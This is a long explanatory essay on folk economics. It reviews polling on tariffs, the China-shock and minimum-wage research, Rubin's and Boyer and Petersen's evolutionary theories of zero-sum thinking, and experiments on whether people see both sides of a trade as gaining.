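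Many people, though, apparently judged the effects of tariffs by their opinion of Trump, so the public's opposition should not be credited to a better understanding of trade. *A majority of Americans say Trump’s tariff policies will have mostly negative* (TerBush 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that in October 2026, 56% of Americans expected his tariff policies to have mostly negative effects on the country and 20% expected mostly positive ones. But 83% of Democrats expected mostly negative effects, compared with 26% of Republicans. In Jo's survey, 83% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans thought the tariffs would raise unemployment, a gap of 43 points, which is wider than the average gap that Sapienza and Zingales found between economists and the public. In a 2024 poll, 48% favoured a 20% increase in tariffs and 40% opposed it, according to Stanford Public Pulse's *Basic Attitudes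 Toward Tariffs* (2026), but opponents have usually been a majority since.

### Chinese imports and lost jobs

The public was closer to the truth than economists had been about how much imports from poor countries harm American workers. In the 1990s most economists who studied the subject thought these imports did little harm, and that people who lost factory jobs would find others fairly soon. China's exports then grew enormously, especially after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

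*The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared places that made the kinds of goods China was beginning to export, such as furniture, with places that did not. Imports from China might also have risen because Americans were buying more of everything, so the economists used China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China itself. Between 1990 and 2007, places more exposed to Chinese imports lost more factory jobs and had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people on disability benefits. The paper attributed about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment over the period to Chinese imports.

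The damage also lasted much longer than economists had expected. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues followed these places to 2019. By then, the total number of jobs had more than recovered, but the share of residents with a job was still depressed. Most of the new jobs were in fields such as health care and retail, and went largely to people who had been too young to work when the factories closed.

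This evidence strongly supports the weaver who doubted that he would find another trade, and it undermines Newcomb's assurance that the harm from cheaper goods is temporary. The example of the cars and the wheat assumed that workers could change occupation without loss, but many furniture workers lost most of their remaining careers. People who blamed imports for what had happened to their towns were often right.

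The same findings are evidence against the fixed-jobs belief, because the number of jobs in these places grew again. They also do not show that trade with China made Americans as a whole poorer. A comparison between places measures how much worse one did than another, so it misses any benefit that both received, such as cheaper clothes. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) built a model of the whole economy to include such benefits, and estimated a small average gain for the United States and a loss of about half a million factory jobs. The findings also do not prove right the 54% who said in 1996 that trade agreements had caused job losses, since most of the growth in Chinese imports came later.

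It is also a mistake to conclude that tariffs would bring the jobs back. According to Jo's summary, a study of the 2018 and 2019 tariffs by Autor and colleagues found no job growth in the newly protected industries and job losses where other countries retaliated, particularly in farming regions. Hufbauer and Zhang (2025), in *How Many Manufacturing Jobs Will Trump's Tariffs Create*, attribute the long decline in manufacturing's share of jobs largely to people spending more on services and less on goods. They estimate that using high tariffs to move one job from services to manufacturing costs American consumers more than $200,000 a year.

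### The minimum wage

Economists also used to be confident that a minimum wage destroys jobs. An employer who has to pay $9 an hour will not hire someone whose work brings in $8. This is the kind of incentive effect that lay people are supposed to miss, and Hanson used it as his example of a standard conclusion that reporters insist on treating sceptically.

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the lower rate. David Card and Alan Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border before and after the change. Employment at the average New Jersey restaurant rose slightly, from 20.4 to 21.0 full-time jobs, counting part-timers as half. In Pennsylvania it fell from 23.3 to 21.2. After critics obtained different results from payroll records, Card and Krueger re-examined the question with official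 data in 2000 and concluded, more cautiously, that the increase had probably had no effect on employment.

Economists can explain how this might happen. Suppose a restaurant employs ten people at $8 an hour and would have to offer $9 to attract an eleventh. It would then have to pay everyone $9, so its wage bill would rise from $80 an hour to $99. The eleventh worker would cost $19, and if he brings in only $15, the restaurant won't hire him. If the law sets a minimum of $9, the first ten workers already cost $90 and the eleventh adds just $9, so the restaurant hires him. But if the law sets a minimum of $16, every worker costs more than he brings in, and the restaurant closes.

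Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer (2019) later examined 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. The number of jobs paying less than the new minimum fell by about as much as the number paying the minimum or slightly more rose. Bigger increases may have different effects. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs, though it was very unsure of the number.

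The share of economists who opposed raising the minimum wage fell from 90% in 1978 to 46% in 2000, according to figures from Friedman's book *Power Without Knowledge* quoted in Econlib's *ReadWithMe Power Without Knowledge Part 7 Friedman on Economists*. Friedman thinks they changed their minds too readily, because 78% of the studies in the 13 years after Card and Krueger's paper still found that minimum wages cause unemployment. If economists were following a fashion, as he claims, they are a poor standard for judging the public, even if their new opinion is correct. But part of the change may be due to the fall in the federal minimum wage's real value. It was worth about a quarter less in 2000 than in 1978, so an economist could have opposed an increase in 1978 and accepted one in 2000 without changing his mind.

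Voters who said that a modest increase in the minimum wage would eliminate few jobs have turned out to be roughly right, and reporters looking for an economist to contradict the standard view could have found a good one. But this does not show that the wealth-allocation view is correct. If a minimum wage only moved money from employers to workers, a minimum of $50 an hour would do no more harm than one of $9, and no economist on either side of the dispute believes that.

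## Explanations from human evolution, 2003 to 2018

Newcomb thought some popular beliefs about work were rooted in human nature, but never explained how they arose. Two later explanations start from the fact that people lived in small foraging bands, without factories, banks or tariffs, for nearly all of human history. The economist Paul Rubin concluded that people have trouble seeing the gains from exchange. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen concluded that people understand exchange quite well when they know the other person, but misunderstand markets because they are full of strangers.

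### Rubin's argument

Rubin offered three kinds of evidence that untrained people think about how wealth is divided rather than how it is produced. He called the evidence "indirect", and none of it came from asking people directly whether one person's gain is another's loss.

Rubin considered his most important evidence to be a 1996 collection of studies, mostly by psychologists, of how people, many of them children, learn about the economy. He found nobody in it who connected prices with how much people produce. The contributors treated a price as something that moves resources towards one person or away from another. In a chapter about wages, adolescents and adults mostly explained differences in pay by how hard people worked, how much they had studied or how important they were to society. Nobody mentioned that higher wages draw workers into jobs where they are more useful.

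A book's omissions reveal little, because the psychologists may not have asked about the missing topics. Rubin anticipated this objection and replied that if specialists in economic learning overlook the role of prices, they are themselves examples of folk economics. The reply is clever, but it offers evidence about a few authors instead of many children. The chapter on wages also mentions the capitalist argument that large pay differences encourage achievement, and anyone who makes that argument has understood an incentive effect.

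Rubin also drew on the 1996 survey. He reasoned that people who think wealth is fixed would not expect growth, which would explain why the public was gloomier than economists but less worried about slow productivity. But people who think wealth is fixed should expect the average family's position to stay the same, and most of the public thought it had worsened. They might have believed that the rich had taken the difference, but economists were more likely than the public to name the gap between rich and poor as a top problem, which is odd if lay people think mainly about how wealth is divided.

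Finally, Rubin cited writers who had reached similar conclusions, including Newcomb and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In 2002 Pinker had described an "intuitive economics" of favours, in which someone who confers a benefit is entitled to an equivalent one in return. He added that such an exchange is zero-sum in goods but not in their value to the people who swap them. If so, people who think this way may still know that both sides gain, as Ann and Ben did with the bicycle. Rubin even found an economist, Paul Krugman, making the zero-sum mistake. Krugman had written in 2002, "If the rich get more, that leaves less for everyone else," which is true only if the total stays the same.

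Rubin argued that people think like this because human minds evolved where there was little specialisation, capital investment or economic growth. Suppose a band of 30 foragers kills an animal that yields 60 kilograms of meat, so an equal share is 2 kilograms. Someone who talks his way to 3 kilograms eats better that week, and the others have a kilogram less between them. Skill at getting a good share helps him at once, while he would gain little from working out how the sharing rule will affect hunting over the next twenty years. Growth would also have been too slow to notice. An economy growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, but one growing by 0.01% a year takes about 7,000.

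Rubin cited evidence that people are very good at some parts of exchange, namely protecting their own interests and catching cheats. But a person can be an excellent bargainer and never notice that trade makes the two parties together better off.

Rubin compared folk economics to speech and economics to reading. Children in normal surroundings learn to speak without lessons, but someone has to teach them to read. Rubin (2007), in *Paul Rubin on Evolution and Trade Policy*, took America's success in lowering its barriers to outsiders as proof that people can learn, though he thought each generation would need to be taught again. The comparison illustrates his view but is not evidence for it, because the need to teach people economics doesn't show that they already have a rival theory. Children also have to learn multiplication, and nobody thinks they start school with mistaken beliefs about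 it.

The weakest step in the argument is from a lack of growth to a zero-sum world. In a *Washington Post* article that Econlib (2007) quotes, Rubin wrote that our ancestors' world was "essentially static", and that this meant one group's gain came at another's expense. But if a good toolmaker gives a good fisherman a spear in return for fish, both benefit, even if neither lives any better than his grandfather did. Several Econlib readers made similar objections. One said that specialisation has obvious benefits even in a small group. Another suggested that bands which refused to trade would have died out after a bad harvest, so the same kind of reasoning could explain why people love trade.

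Rubin later put more of the blame on economists. His 2013 presidential address to the Southern Economic Association was about "emporiophobia", his word for the fear of markets. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Stress Cooperation, Not Competition, to Combat “Emporiophobia”* (2013), he said economists had made a "fundamental semantic error" by talking so much about competition, when markets are cooperative. In *Emporiophobia (Fear of Markets)* (2014), he reported that a sample of introductory textbooks mentioned competition eight times as often as cooperation, on average.

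This advice is hard to reconcile with his earlier theory, because people who cannot see the gains from exchange will not start to see them because of a friendlier word. Rubin had taken a more optimistic view of human nature in a 2002 book. As Boyer describes it, he argued that trade grows out of an evolved capacity for cooperation, and that people's habit of choosing their own partners inclines them towards free exchange. Boyer and Petersen built their explanation on much the same idea.

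### Eight beliefs and three rejected explanations

Boyer and Petersen set out to explain eight beliefs:

1. International trade is zero-sum and has bad effects.
2. Immigrants "steal" jobs.
3. Immigrants abuse the welfare system.
4. Welfare programmes are necessary, but scroungers abuse them.
5. Markets are bad for society.
6. The profit motive harms the general welfare.
7. Labour is the source of value.
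8. Price regulation has the effects its authors intend.

They reconstructed these beliefs from survey answers, political speeches and journalism, because people often express them vaguely. They admit that there is little evidence on how common each one is. In a comment published with their article, Rubin added four more, all of which he derived from zero-sum thinking. Two of these are that a minimum wage has no effect on employment and that a society can reduce inequality at no cost. A third, that a tax system is best judged by its fairness, is a value judgment that a well-trained economist could hold.

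Boyer and Petersen rejected ignorance as an explanation because the same few beliefs recur. Self-interest can explain why an American factory worker opposes trade with China, but many people dislike markets even though they get cheaper goods from them. Party loyalty gives people a motive to blame or excuse the government for a recession, but they still need some idea of how the economy works to do either.

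Boyer and Petersen complained that naming a bias often just describes the behaviour again. Psychologists say that people pay more attention to recent and vivid information because of an "availability heuristic", but this term means little more than that they do. In the same way, an anti-foreign bias does little to explain why people dislike trade with foreigners. Boyer and Petersen wanted what biologists call an ultimate explanation, which gives the reason a trait exists, as well as a proximate one, which describes how it works. For a sweet tooth, a proximate explanation would describe the taste buds, and an ultimate one would be that sugar was once scarce and kept people alive. Caplan could fairly reply that he named his four biases to measure them, and that finding out how people go wrong is a separate job from finding out why.

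### From headline to belief

Boyer and Petersen describe the mind as a collection of specialised systems, each of which evolved to solve one recurring problem. Face recognition is an example. People automatically see a face in two dots and a line if the marks are in the right places, but not if they are scrambled. They are aware of the face but not of how they recognised it. Boyer and Petersen think humans have similar systems for dealing with one another, including ones for spotting people who take without giving, choosing partners, sharing food, siding with allies and working out who owns what.

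When a piece of economic news fits one of these systems, it produces an intuition, such as a sense of threat. People then look for words to explain the intuition, or accept words that someone else offers, and so form an explicit belief. Others with the same intuition find the belief easy to understand and repeat. If they hear a garbled or unusual version, they tend to restore the familiar one. The model therefore requires only that people be more receptive when a politician tells them that imports destroy jobs, not that they be born believing it. It also allows for the businessman who does well on eBay and wants to blockade Japan, because his bids and his opinions need not come from the same source.

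Boyer and Petersen's first worked example is a headline such as "China sells more to the U.S. than to Russia". They argue that people treat a nation as a coalition, a group whose members share interests and rivals. In their account, coalitions often compete for things that really are scarce, such as territory, status and allies, so people evolved to assume that a rival group's success is their own group's loss. Americans who read that China is selling a great deal therefore feel that America is losing. They can feel this without misunderstanding exchange, because they are reasoning about trade as they would about a contest between tribes.

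This leads to testable predictions. Trade with a rival should seem worse than trade with an ally, and nobody should worry that growth in Vermont will hurt Texas. The American alarm about Japanese investment in the 1980s, when British investment was larger, fits the first prediction well. However, the theory has trouble explaining why people like exports. Politicians of every party boast about selling aeroplanes to China, but if Americans saw every gain for China as a loss for America, they should resent these sales, since the Chinese would not buy the aeroplanes unless they gained.

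The example of welfare rests on better evidence. Foragers often share large game with the whole band but share gathered plants mainly with close relatives. Hunting depends heavily on luck, so sharing a kill insures a hunter against the days he comes home with nothing. This insurance fails if some members eat but never hunt, so people had reason to watch for free riders. They also had reason to forgive a man with a broken leg, because he would hunt again when it healed. Boyer and Petersen think people apply the same test to someone on unemployment benefit, asking whether he is unlucky or lazy.

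Petersen tested this in Denmark and the United States using memory errors. If people mix up two individuals, they have probably put them in the same mental category. His participants confused lazy welfare recipients with people who cheat in everyday life, and unlucky recipients with people who return favours, but they rarely confused someone in one group with someone in the other. In another study, he and Lene Aarøe compared Americans with Scandinavians, whose welfare states are far more generous. Differences in support for welfare disappeared once participants read two sentences saying whether a particular recipient was lazy or unfortunate. Among Danish political science students, differences between left and right disappeared in the same way.

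These experiments are good evidence that people in countries with very different institutions judge welfare by whether the recipient deserves it. They are less informative about folk economics, because deciding whether a man deserves help requires no belief about how benefits affect the economy.

The suspicion of free riding may also explain how people can believe both that immigrants take their jobs and that they live on welfare. A newcomer to any group receives its benefits before contributing anything, and groups from the Marines to student clubs put recruits through unpleasant initiations. If people regard both jobs and welfare as things their nation built up, an immigrant who uses either seems to be taking something he did not help build. Boyer and Petersen point out that this leaves immigrants with almost no way to win approval.

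### Where the two theories conflict

Both theories trace folk economics to the Stone Age, but they disagree about what goes wrong. Rubin thinks people notice an exchange but miss the gain from it. Boyer and Petersen think natural selection gave people a rudimentary ability to compare what a thing is worth to themselves and to someone else, and a desire to trade when both would benefit. In their view, modern markets trouble people because the signs of a safe exchange are missing. The buyer may know nothing about the seller and never see him again, and one of them may be a huge company. A shopper who switches bakers to save ten cents is doing what economists recommend, but a forager who switched trading partners for a better offer would be abandoning his friends.

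Boyer and Petersen are much closer to Rubin on price controls. They suggest that a landlord who raises the rent without improving the flat looks like a cheat, so a rent cap seems to put things right. This way of thinking doesn't lead people to ask why landlords offer flats at all, so they take the number of flats as given. This is Rubin's wealth-allocation view, reached by a different argument. Boyer and Petersen give another example of a neglected indirect effect, this one inconvenient for a different political party. Many people assume that welfare aimed only at the poor helps them most, but comparative studies have found that universal programmes redistribute more, because the middle class also benefits from them and votes to keep them generous.

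People widely think that unemployment benefits encourage laziness. This is a problem for Rubin, who held that folk economics does not allow for incentives at all, because these people expect a payment to change how much others work. Rubin might answer that they are complaining about the recipients' character. But someone who thinks a lower benefit would send people back to work has reasoned much as an economist would, whatever he thinks of their character.

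The theories also differ on whether the beliefs are connected. Rubin derives nearly all of them from one premise, so a person who holds one should tend to hold the others. Boyer and Petersen deny that lay people have any general theory of the economy, and cite a study in which two researchers interviewed 95 people and found "95 unique cognitive models". In their view, people make up many of their opinions on the spot when a pollster asks, and their answers depend on which intuition the question triggers.

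### What the critics said

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 32 commentaries with Boyer and Petersen's article. Some critics argued that a theory with so many ingredients could explain anything. If people thinking about trade looked only for free riders and ignored coalitions, they would notice that a steel company protected by a tariff charges its customers more and gives them nothing extra, and they would hate protectionism. The theory can explain why people don't hate it, but only by choosing afterwards which mental system matters. Boyer and Petersen have a partial defence, because psychologists had found evidence for each system before anyone applied it to economics. That evidence is a good reason to believe the systems exist, but it does not show which of them people use when they think about steel tariffs.

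The same critics thought a simpler idea was enough, namely that people notice what is immediate and obvious and neglect what is distant, as Bastiat had said in his 1850 essay on what is seen and what is not seen. Boyer and Petersen (2018) borrowed his phrase for the title of their reply, *What is seen and what is not seen in the economy*. They argued that specific features of the evolved mind explain why people see some parts of the economy and not others, and that general-purpose biases don't explain this well. They have a point, because a shopper can see the low price of a Chinese television at least as easily as a factory closure two states away, so it isn't enough to say that people notice what is in front of them.

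Culture and history posed a more serious problem for a theory based on a shared human nature. Economic beliefs differ between countries and education levels, and they can change within a few years, as American opinion on trade did after 2008. The critics also asked why scientists had convinced nearly everyone that the earth is round, which is not intuitive, while economists had made so little progress in 250 years of explaining trade. Boyer and Petersen replied that critics had misunderstood the role of variation in evolutionary psychology. In their view, a person's surroundings calibrate evolved systems, much as all children can learn a language but learn the one they hear. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test unless they specify in advance which surroundings should produce which beliefs.

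Some commentators thought the article neglected the people who spread economic ideas, such as party leaders and journalists. Boyer and Petersen had discussed one such case. During the financial crisis, British voters changed their minds about how much control the government has over the economy, depending on whether their own party was in power. Boyer and Petersen also regard this as coalitional psychology, with parties in place of nations. But party loyalty can lead people to favour free trade as easily as tariffs, so it cannot explain why one belief is more common. Acerbi and Sacco (2018) suggested that economists try to convey good economic reasoning through stories with characters and emotion.

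It was also unclear how widespread some of the eight beliefs were. In the 2014 European Social Survey, 40% of Britons said immigration was good for the economy and 36% said it was bad. Boyer and Petersen require only that a belief be common enough to matter in politics, so this result does not refute them. But if a belief comes naturally to everyone, it is surprising that more people hold the opposite view.

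Ross (2018), in *Folk-economics*, offered an explanation that does not rely on Stone Age conditions. All but one of the eight beliefs concern the economy as a whole, which nobody experiences directly. People may extend to it what they learned from their own dealings in markets. A shopkeeper who sells more than he buys gets richer, and a family that spends more than it earns gets into debt, so it is natural to suppose that a country works the same way. People who reason like this may have had no belief about the trade balance until someone asked them.

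The most damaging criticism came from the psychologist Samuel Johnson, who liked the evolutionary approach but doubted that coalitions explain why people dislike trade. Johnson (2018), in *Why Do People Believe in a Zero-Sum Economy?*, cited his own experiments, in which people thought that Arizona lost by importing shoes from Iowa, though it lost less than when the shoes came from Thailand. He also pointed out that people think the country that gets the money has won, as the mercantilists did. Foragers had no money, so if people's intuitions date from that time, they should be puzzled that anyone gives up good shoes for pieces of paper, and should think that the country that gets the shoes has won. Johnson concluded that people value money above the goods it can buy, and that they often forget to consider why each party wanted the exchange. He allowed that coalitions may strengthen the dislike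 of trade when the seller is a rival.

Boyer and Petersen agreed that much of their theory had not been tested directly. In the original article, they stated that this was true of their explanations of the fear of markets and of faith in price regulation. Some of their critics, also evolutionary psychologists, reported a small experiment on pay. They asked two groups of 99 Americans what a chief executive and an unskilled worker should earn. When the chief executive had raised yearly profits by $500,000, the typical answer was 6 times the worker's pay. When he had raised them by $12 million, it was 14 times. The ratio only slightly more than doubled for a contribution 24 times as large, but people do take account of what someone contributes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they count only physical labour as a source of value.

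### What would tell the theories apart

Evidence about children would help test Rubin's comparison with speech. If zero-sum belief comes as naturally as talking, children should show it early and in every kind of society. Johnson noted that if people start to equate wealth with money only late in childhood, the idea is less likely to be innate. But even an early and universal belief might come from experience, since children everywhere fight over toys and slices of cake. Foster had suggested that villagers thought of wealth as fixed because in their village it nearly was. To separate his explanation from Rubin's, researchers would have to compare people who grew up with different amounts of economic growth.

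Boyer and Petersen proposed experiments on price controls that vary how much the seller resembles a cheat. Researchers could describe one landlord as greedy and another as struggling with higher costs, and ask what a rent cap would do to the number of flats. It would favour Boyer and Petersen's theory if people ignored supply only when the landlord was greedy, but Rubin's simpler theory would be enough if they ignored it in both cases. Researchers could also tell people that some landlords will sell up, and see whether those angry at the landlord discount the warning.

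The theories differ most clearly over ordinary exchanges. This is roughly what each implies people will say about who gains:

| Exchange | Rubin | Boyer and Petersen | Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swap eggs for honey | No overall gain | Both gain | Neither gains or loses |
| A woman buys a shirt from a shopkeeper she knows | One gains at the other's expense | Both gain | The shopkeeper gains and she loses |
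| Arizona buys shoes from Iowa | One state gains at the other's expense | Little reason to object | Iowa gains and Arizona loses |
| America buys shoes from a rival country | America loses | America loses | America loses |

All three theories predict the same answers about trade with a rival country, which is what pollsters usually ask about, so even a large poll on trade with China cannot show which theory is right. A few hundred answers to questions about eggs and shirts would be more useful.

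## Experiments on whether both sides are seen to gain

In the earliest of these experiments, *Support for trade restrictions, attitudes, and understanding of comparative advantage*, Baron and Kemp (2004) used motorbikes as an example to test whether people who favour limits on imports also fail to see how trade can raise output. They found that most lay people understood comparative advantage poorly, and that those who understood it less tended to be more protectionist.

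Kemp (2008), in *Lay attitudes to trade with low-wage countries*, repeated the test with 68 New Zealanders and half of the original questions. In one of them, a firm has two branches that make motorbike parts at these costs:

| | Engine | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A | $100 | $80 |
| Branch B | $180 | $100 |

Each branch has a fixed number of workers, who can switch between engines and frames but cannot move to the other branch. At present each branch makes equal numbers of engines and frames. Participants had to say how the firm should divide the work.

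Branch A makes both parts more cheaply than branch B, like the American who was better at both cars and wheat. But an engine costs A as much as 1.25 frames and B as much as 1.8 frames, so A should concentrate on engines and B on frames. In an easier version, B made engines for $80, so each branch was cheaper at one part and people could find the answer by comparing the branches' costs.

Participants earned a point for giving all of a part to the branch with the comparative advantage in it, and half a point for giving it most. They lost the same amounts for favouring the wrong branch. Always picking the cheaper branch would have scored 4 out of 8, with full marks on the two easy questions and zero on the two hard ones. The average was only 3, partly because some people split the work equally. The marking was a little unfair, though. If costs reflect workers' time and each branch makes only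 one part, the firm makes too many frames and its output of complete motorbikes falls by a tenth. The best plan has B make a few engines as well, which scores half a point less than full marks.

The correlation between test scores and support for import restrictions was −0.34, so scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in that support. Even this link may not be due to understanding trade, because people who are good at such puzzles may also differ in education, which is itself associated with support for trade.

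Kemp also asked 65 New Zealanders and 75 eastern Germans whether various imports would benefit their own country and the country that sold them. On a scale from 1 ("certainly not") to 5 ("certainly yes"), the average rating was above the midpoint for both countries, in both samples. When the imports competed with a German firm, the Germans gave both countries lower ratings. Germany's fell from 3.83 to 2.88, and the other country's from 4.03 to 3.79. If people thought of trade as zero-sum, anything that lowered one country's rating should have raised the other's.

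The New Zealanders were most in favour of restricting imports when the foreign firm paid low wages and its owners made high profits. They also thought the foreign country benefited least in that case, so some of their protectionism seems to have come from concern for foreign workers. Kemp doubted that restrictions would help those workers, who may have no better job to go to.

### Grades that nobody has to share

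In *Zero-sum bias*, Meegan (2010) tested whether people hold zero-sum beliefs even when nothing is scarce. The University of Guelph in Canada forbids its teachers to ration high grades, so one student's A doesn't reduce the others' chances of getting one. Meegan told 556 Guelph students that 19 members of a class of 20 had given presentations, showed them the 19 grades, and asked what the last student would get. Half the participants saw mostly high grades, which should suggest a generous marker and so another high grade. The other half saw grades spread evenly around a C.

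Judging from Meegan's test statistics, 66 of the 278 students who saw mostly high grades predicted a D or an F, compared with 12 of the 278 who saw the balanced set. The 66 seem to have thought that the good grades were running out. Yet exactly half of the students who saw mostly high grades predicted an A or a B, so the bias affected only a minority.

Another 308 students took part in a test of whether the predictions came from a different mistake, that of the gambler who expects black after a run of reds. If so, students who saw mostly low grades should have made more high predictions. They did not, and if anything they made fewer. So the students worried only about good grades running out.

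A reminder of the grading policy removed most of the effect. Meegan showed mostly high grades to another 368 students and told half of them that university policy ruled out any fixed number of As. Of the 184 students who were told this, 14 predicted a D or an F, compared with 41 of the 184 who were not. Meegan granted that the students' suspicion was not foolish, since whole classes seldom get very high grades in practice. He also worried that publicizing the bias would lead people to dismiss correct zero-sum conclusions.

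Students in a class do not trade their grades, so Meegan's experiments show how people think about sharing things out, not whether they think a buyer and a seller can both gain.

### Shirts, cars and hamburgers

Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, tested directly whether people think both sides gain from a trade. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and kept the 86 who answered some check questions correctly. Each participant read 12 very short stories. Four were about someone buying a good, four about someone buying a service, and four about two people swapping goods. In one, Sally goes to Tony's clothing store and pays him $30 for a shirt. Participants then rated how well off Sally and Tony now were, from −5 ("worse than before") through 0 ("same as before") to 5 ("better than before").

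The supplement to *Win–Win Denial*, the longer paper that Johnson and his co-authors wrote about this work, gives the results for each story. These are six of the eight purchases:

| Purchase | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Both gain | Seller gains, buyer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive oil, $8 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 46.5% | 34.9% |
| Chocolate bar, $2 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 46.5% | 27.9% |
| Shirt, $30 | 0.42 | 2.16 | 53.5% | 38.4% |
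| Car, $33,000 | −0.02 | 3.09 | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Haircut, $15 | 1.10 | 1.92 | 60.5% | 19.8% |
| One-hour massage, $60 | 1.35 | 2.07 | 67.4% | 17.4% |

Across all eight purchases, participants thought the buyer ended up worse off 32% of the time and the seller 6% of the time. They were more pessimistic about goods than about services.

The averages for the car are misleading on their own. Of the 86 people, 45 thought that both sides gained and 34 thought the buyer lost, so few thought the car made no difference to him. These opposing views produced an average of −0.02 for the buyer. If the 45 gave him +2 on average, the 34 needed to give him only about −2.6 to bring the overall average down to zero.

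Participants rated swaps lowest. When Mark traded his soy sauce for his neighbour Fred's vinegar, 43% of participants thought neither man was better or worse off, and 31% thought both gained. When two colleagues swapped a Burger King hamburger for a McDonald's one, the figures were 37% and 29%.

None of the theories of folk economics predicted all of this. Boyer and Petersen's view that people understand ordinary exchange best fits the results for the shirt purchase, where most people thought both sides gained. It fits the results for the swaps poorly, even though swaps resemble what foragers did far more than shopping does. Johnson and colleagues treat the swaps as evidence against the idea that evolution equipped people to understand barter but not money. But their swaps were rather pointless. Someone who exchanges one hamburger for another gains little on any theory, unlike a forager who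 gave a spear for fish he lacked.

### Whether "pervasive" is the right word

Johnson and colleagues concluded that zero-sum beliefs are "pervasive", and reported that 88% of participants considered at least one of the 12 exchanges to be zero-sum or worse. They counted an exchange as zero-sum or worse if the two parties' ratings added up to zero or less. The 88% would therefore include a participant who thought that 11 exchanges made both people better off and that the hamburger exchange made no difference.

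The same measure gives a much milder result if one counts exchanges instead of people. The average participant put 53% of the swaps in this class, but only 19% of the purchases. Many who thought a buyer had lost must have thought that the seller gained more. Someone who gives Sally −1 and Tony +3 doesn't believe the sale was zero-sum, because those scores add up to a net gain. A better term for such answers is "win-win denial", which means judging that at least one party to a voluntary exchange doesn't benefit, whatever the total.

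In a passage that Econlib quotes, the researchers considered the objection that their results could be read more optimistically. They replied that economic theory says all or nearly all voluntary exchanges benefit both sides, so the share of people who see both sides gaining should be compared with 100%. This is a good reason to think that people make a mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistake is pervasive, because the most common answer for all eight purchases was that both sides gained.

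Even 100% may be too high a standard, since people do buy cars they cannot afford. One of Econlib's readers pointed out that participants may also have compared the purchase with a better one, much as an economist would. If Sally values the shirt at $50 but could have bought it for $25 down the road, buying it for $30 leaves her $20 better off than having no shirt, but $5 worse off than buying it at the cheaper shop.

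But a mistaken standard cannot easily explain why participants thought buyers lost five times as often as sellers.

### Why the buyer seems to lose

Participants may simply have misunderstood the question. "How well off" could sound like a question about money, and Sally does have $30 less. When the researchers asked other people how much each party had "benefited", the share of purchases in which the buyer was seen to lose fell from 32% to 15%. But the new wording may understate how often people think buyers lose, since a buyer can benefit from something that was not worth its price.

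*Win–Win Denial* reports a stricter test, in which participants were first told that being better off includes convenience, health, pleasure and anything else a person might trade for. They then had to show that they had understood, for example by answering that Judy is worse off if she finds $5 but loses a concert ticket for which she would have paid $50. The 69 people who passed all the checks still thought that buyers lost in just over 40% of purchases of goods, about the same share as in the first experiment, and that sellers lost in 2%. Misunderstanding of what "better off" means therefore explains little of the gap between buyers and sellers.

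Johnson and his co-authors prefer the two causes Johnson gave in his comment on Boyer and Petersen: people mistake money for wealth, and they forget to ask why the buyer chose to buy.

The researchers tested the idea about money by taking the price out of the stories. Participants read instead that Sally earned $20 an hour after tax and had worked for an hour and a half to pay for the shirt. When the same people judged both kinds of story, this narrowed the gap between buyers and sellers. When different people judged each kind, the share of purchases in which participants thought the buyer lost fell only from 32% to 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect on swaps was clearer, with participants judging a trader no better or worse off 25% of the time instead of 41%. But this is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the original stories about swaps never mentioned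 money and so had no price to remove.

The evidence that people forget the buyer's reasons is stronger. When the researchers added that Sally bought the shirt "because she wanted the shirt", the share of purchases in which participants thought the buyer lost fell from 32% to 13%, although this reason gave them almost no new information. A more informative reason, that Sally loves Taylor Swift and the singer once wore a similar shirt, lowered the share to 12%. If participants had needed information about Sally's tastes, the second reason should have helped much more than the first. Some participants, however, may have taken the extra sentence as a hint that the purchase went well.

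The researchers also made the participant the buyer, so that "you" pay Tony $30 for a shirt. Participants thought they would lose about as often as they had thought Sally would. Many of them may have been right, because someone who doesn't want the shirt would be worse off buying it. But they were wrong to assume the same about Sally, who had chosen to go to the shop and buy one.

Another Econlib reader noticed that this cannot be the whole explanation. By the same reasoning, someone who would happily pay $40 for the shirt should think that Tony lost by selling it, but hardly anyone thought that sellers lost. Perhaps participants knew that shopkeepers want money but didn't know whether Sally liked the shirt. However, even when the stories explained why the buyer wanted the item, participants judged buyers to have lost about seven times as often as sellers. So people probably do give money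 some extra weight, or else assume that a shop always comes out ahead.

In another version, participants first had to say whether Sally preferred the shirt or the $30. Nearly all said the shirt, but in about a quarter of those cases they then said the buyer was worse off. Economists would call this a contradiction, because they usually measure how well off people are by what they prefer. But many people think that a smoker prefers a cigarette to his money and is worse off for buying it.

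### Kidneys and warehouse work

Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado (2026), in *Losers and winners*, used the same rating scale with 105 Americans and 14 exchanges, some ordinary and some morally controversial. For the ordinary ones, participants thought the buyer lost 30% of the time and the seller 8%, close to the original 32% and 6%. They thought both sides gained only 39% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for the purchases in the original experiment. The choice of exchanges may explain part of the difference.

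The researchers expected people to be gloomier about exchanges such as kidney sales, sex work and paid surrogacy, but the difference was small and could have been chance. Participants were more likely to think that the seller lost in these exchanges (20%). For surrogacy and sex work, they still named the seller as the winner more often than the buyer, although critics usually worry about the seller.

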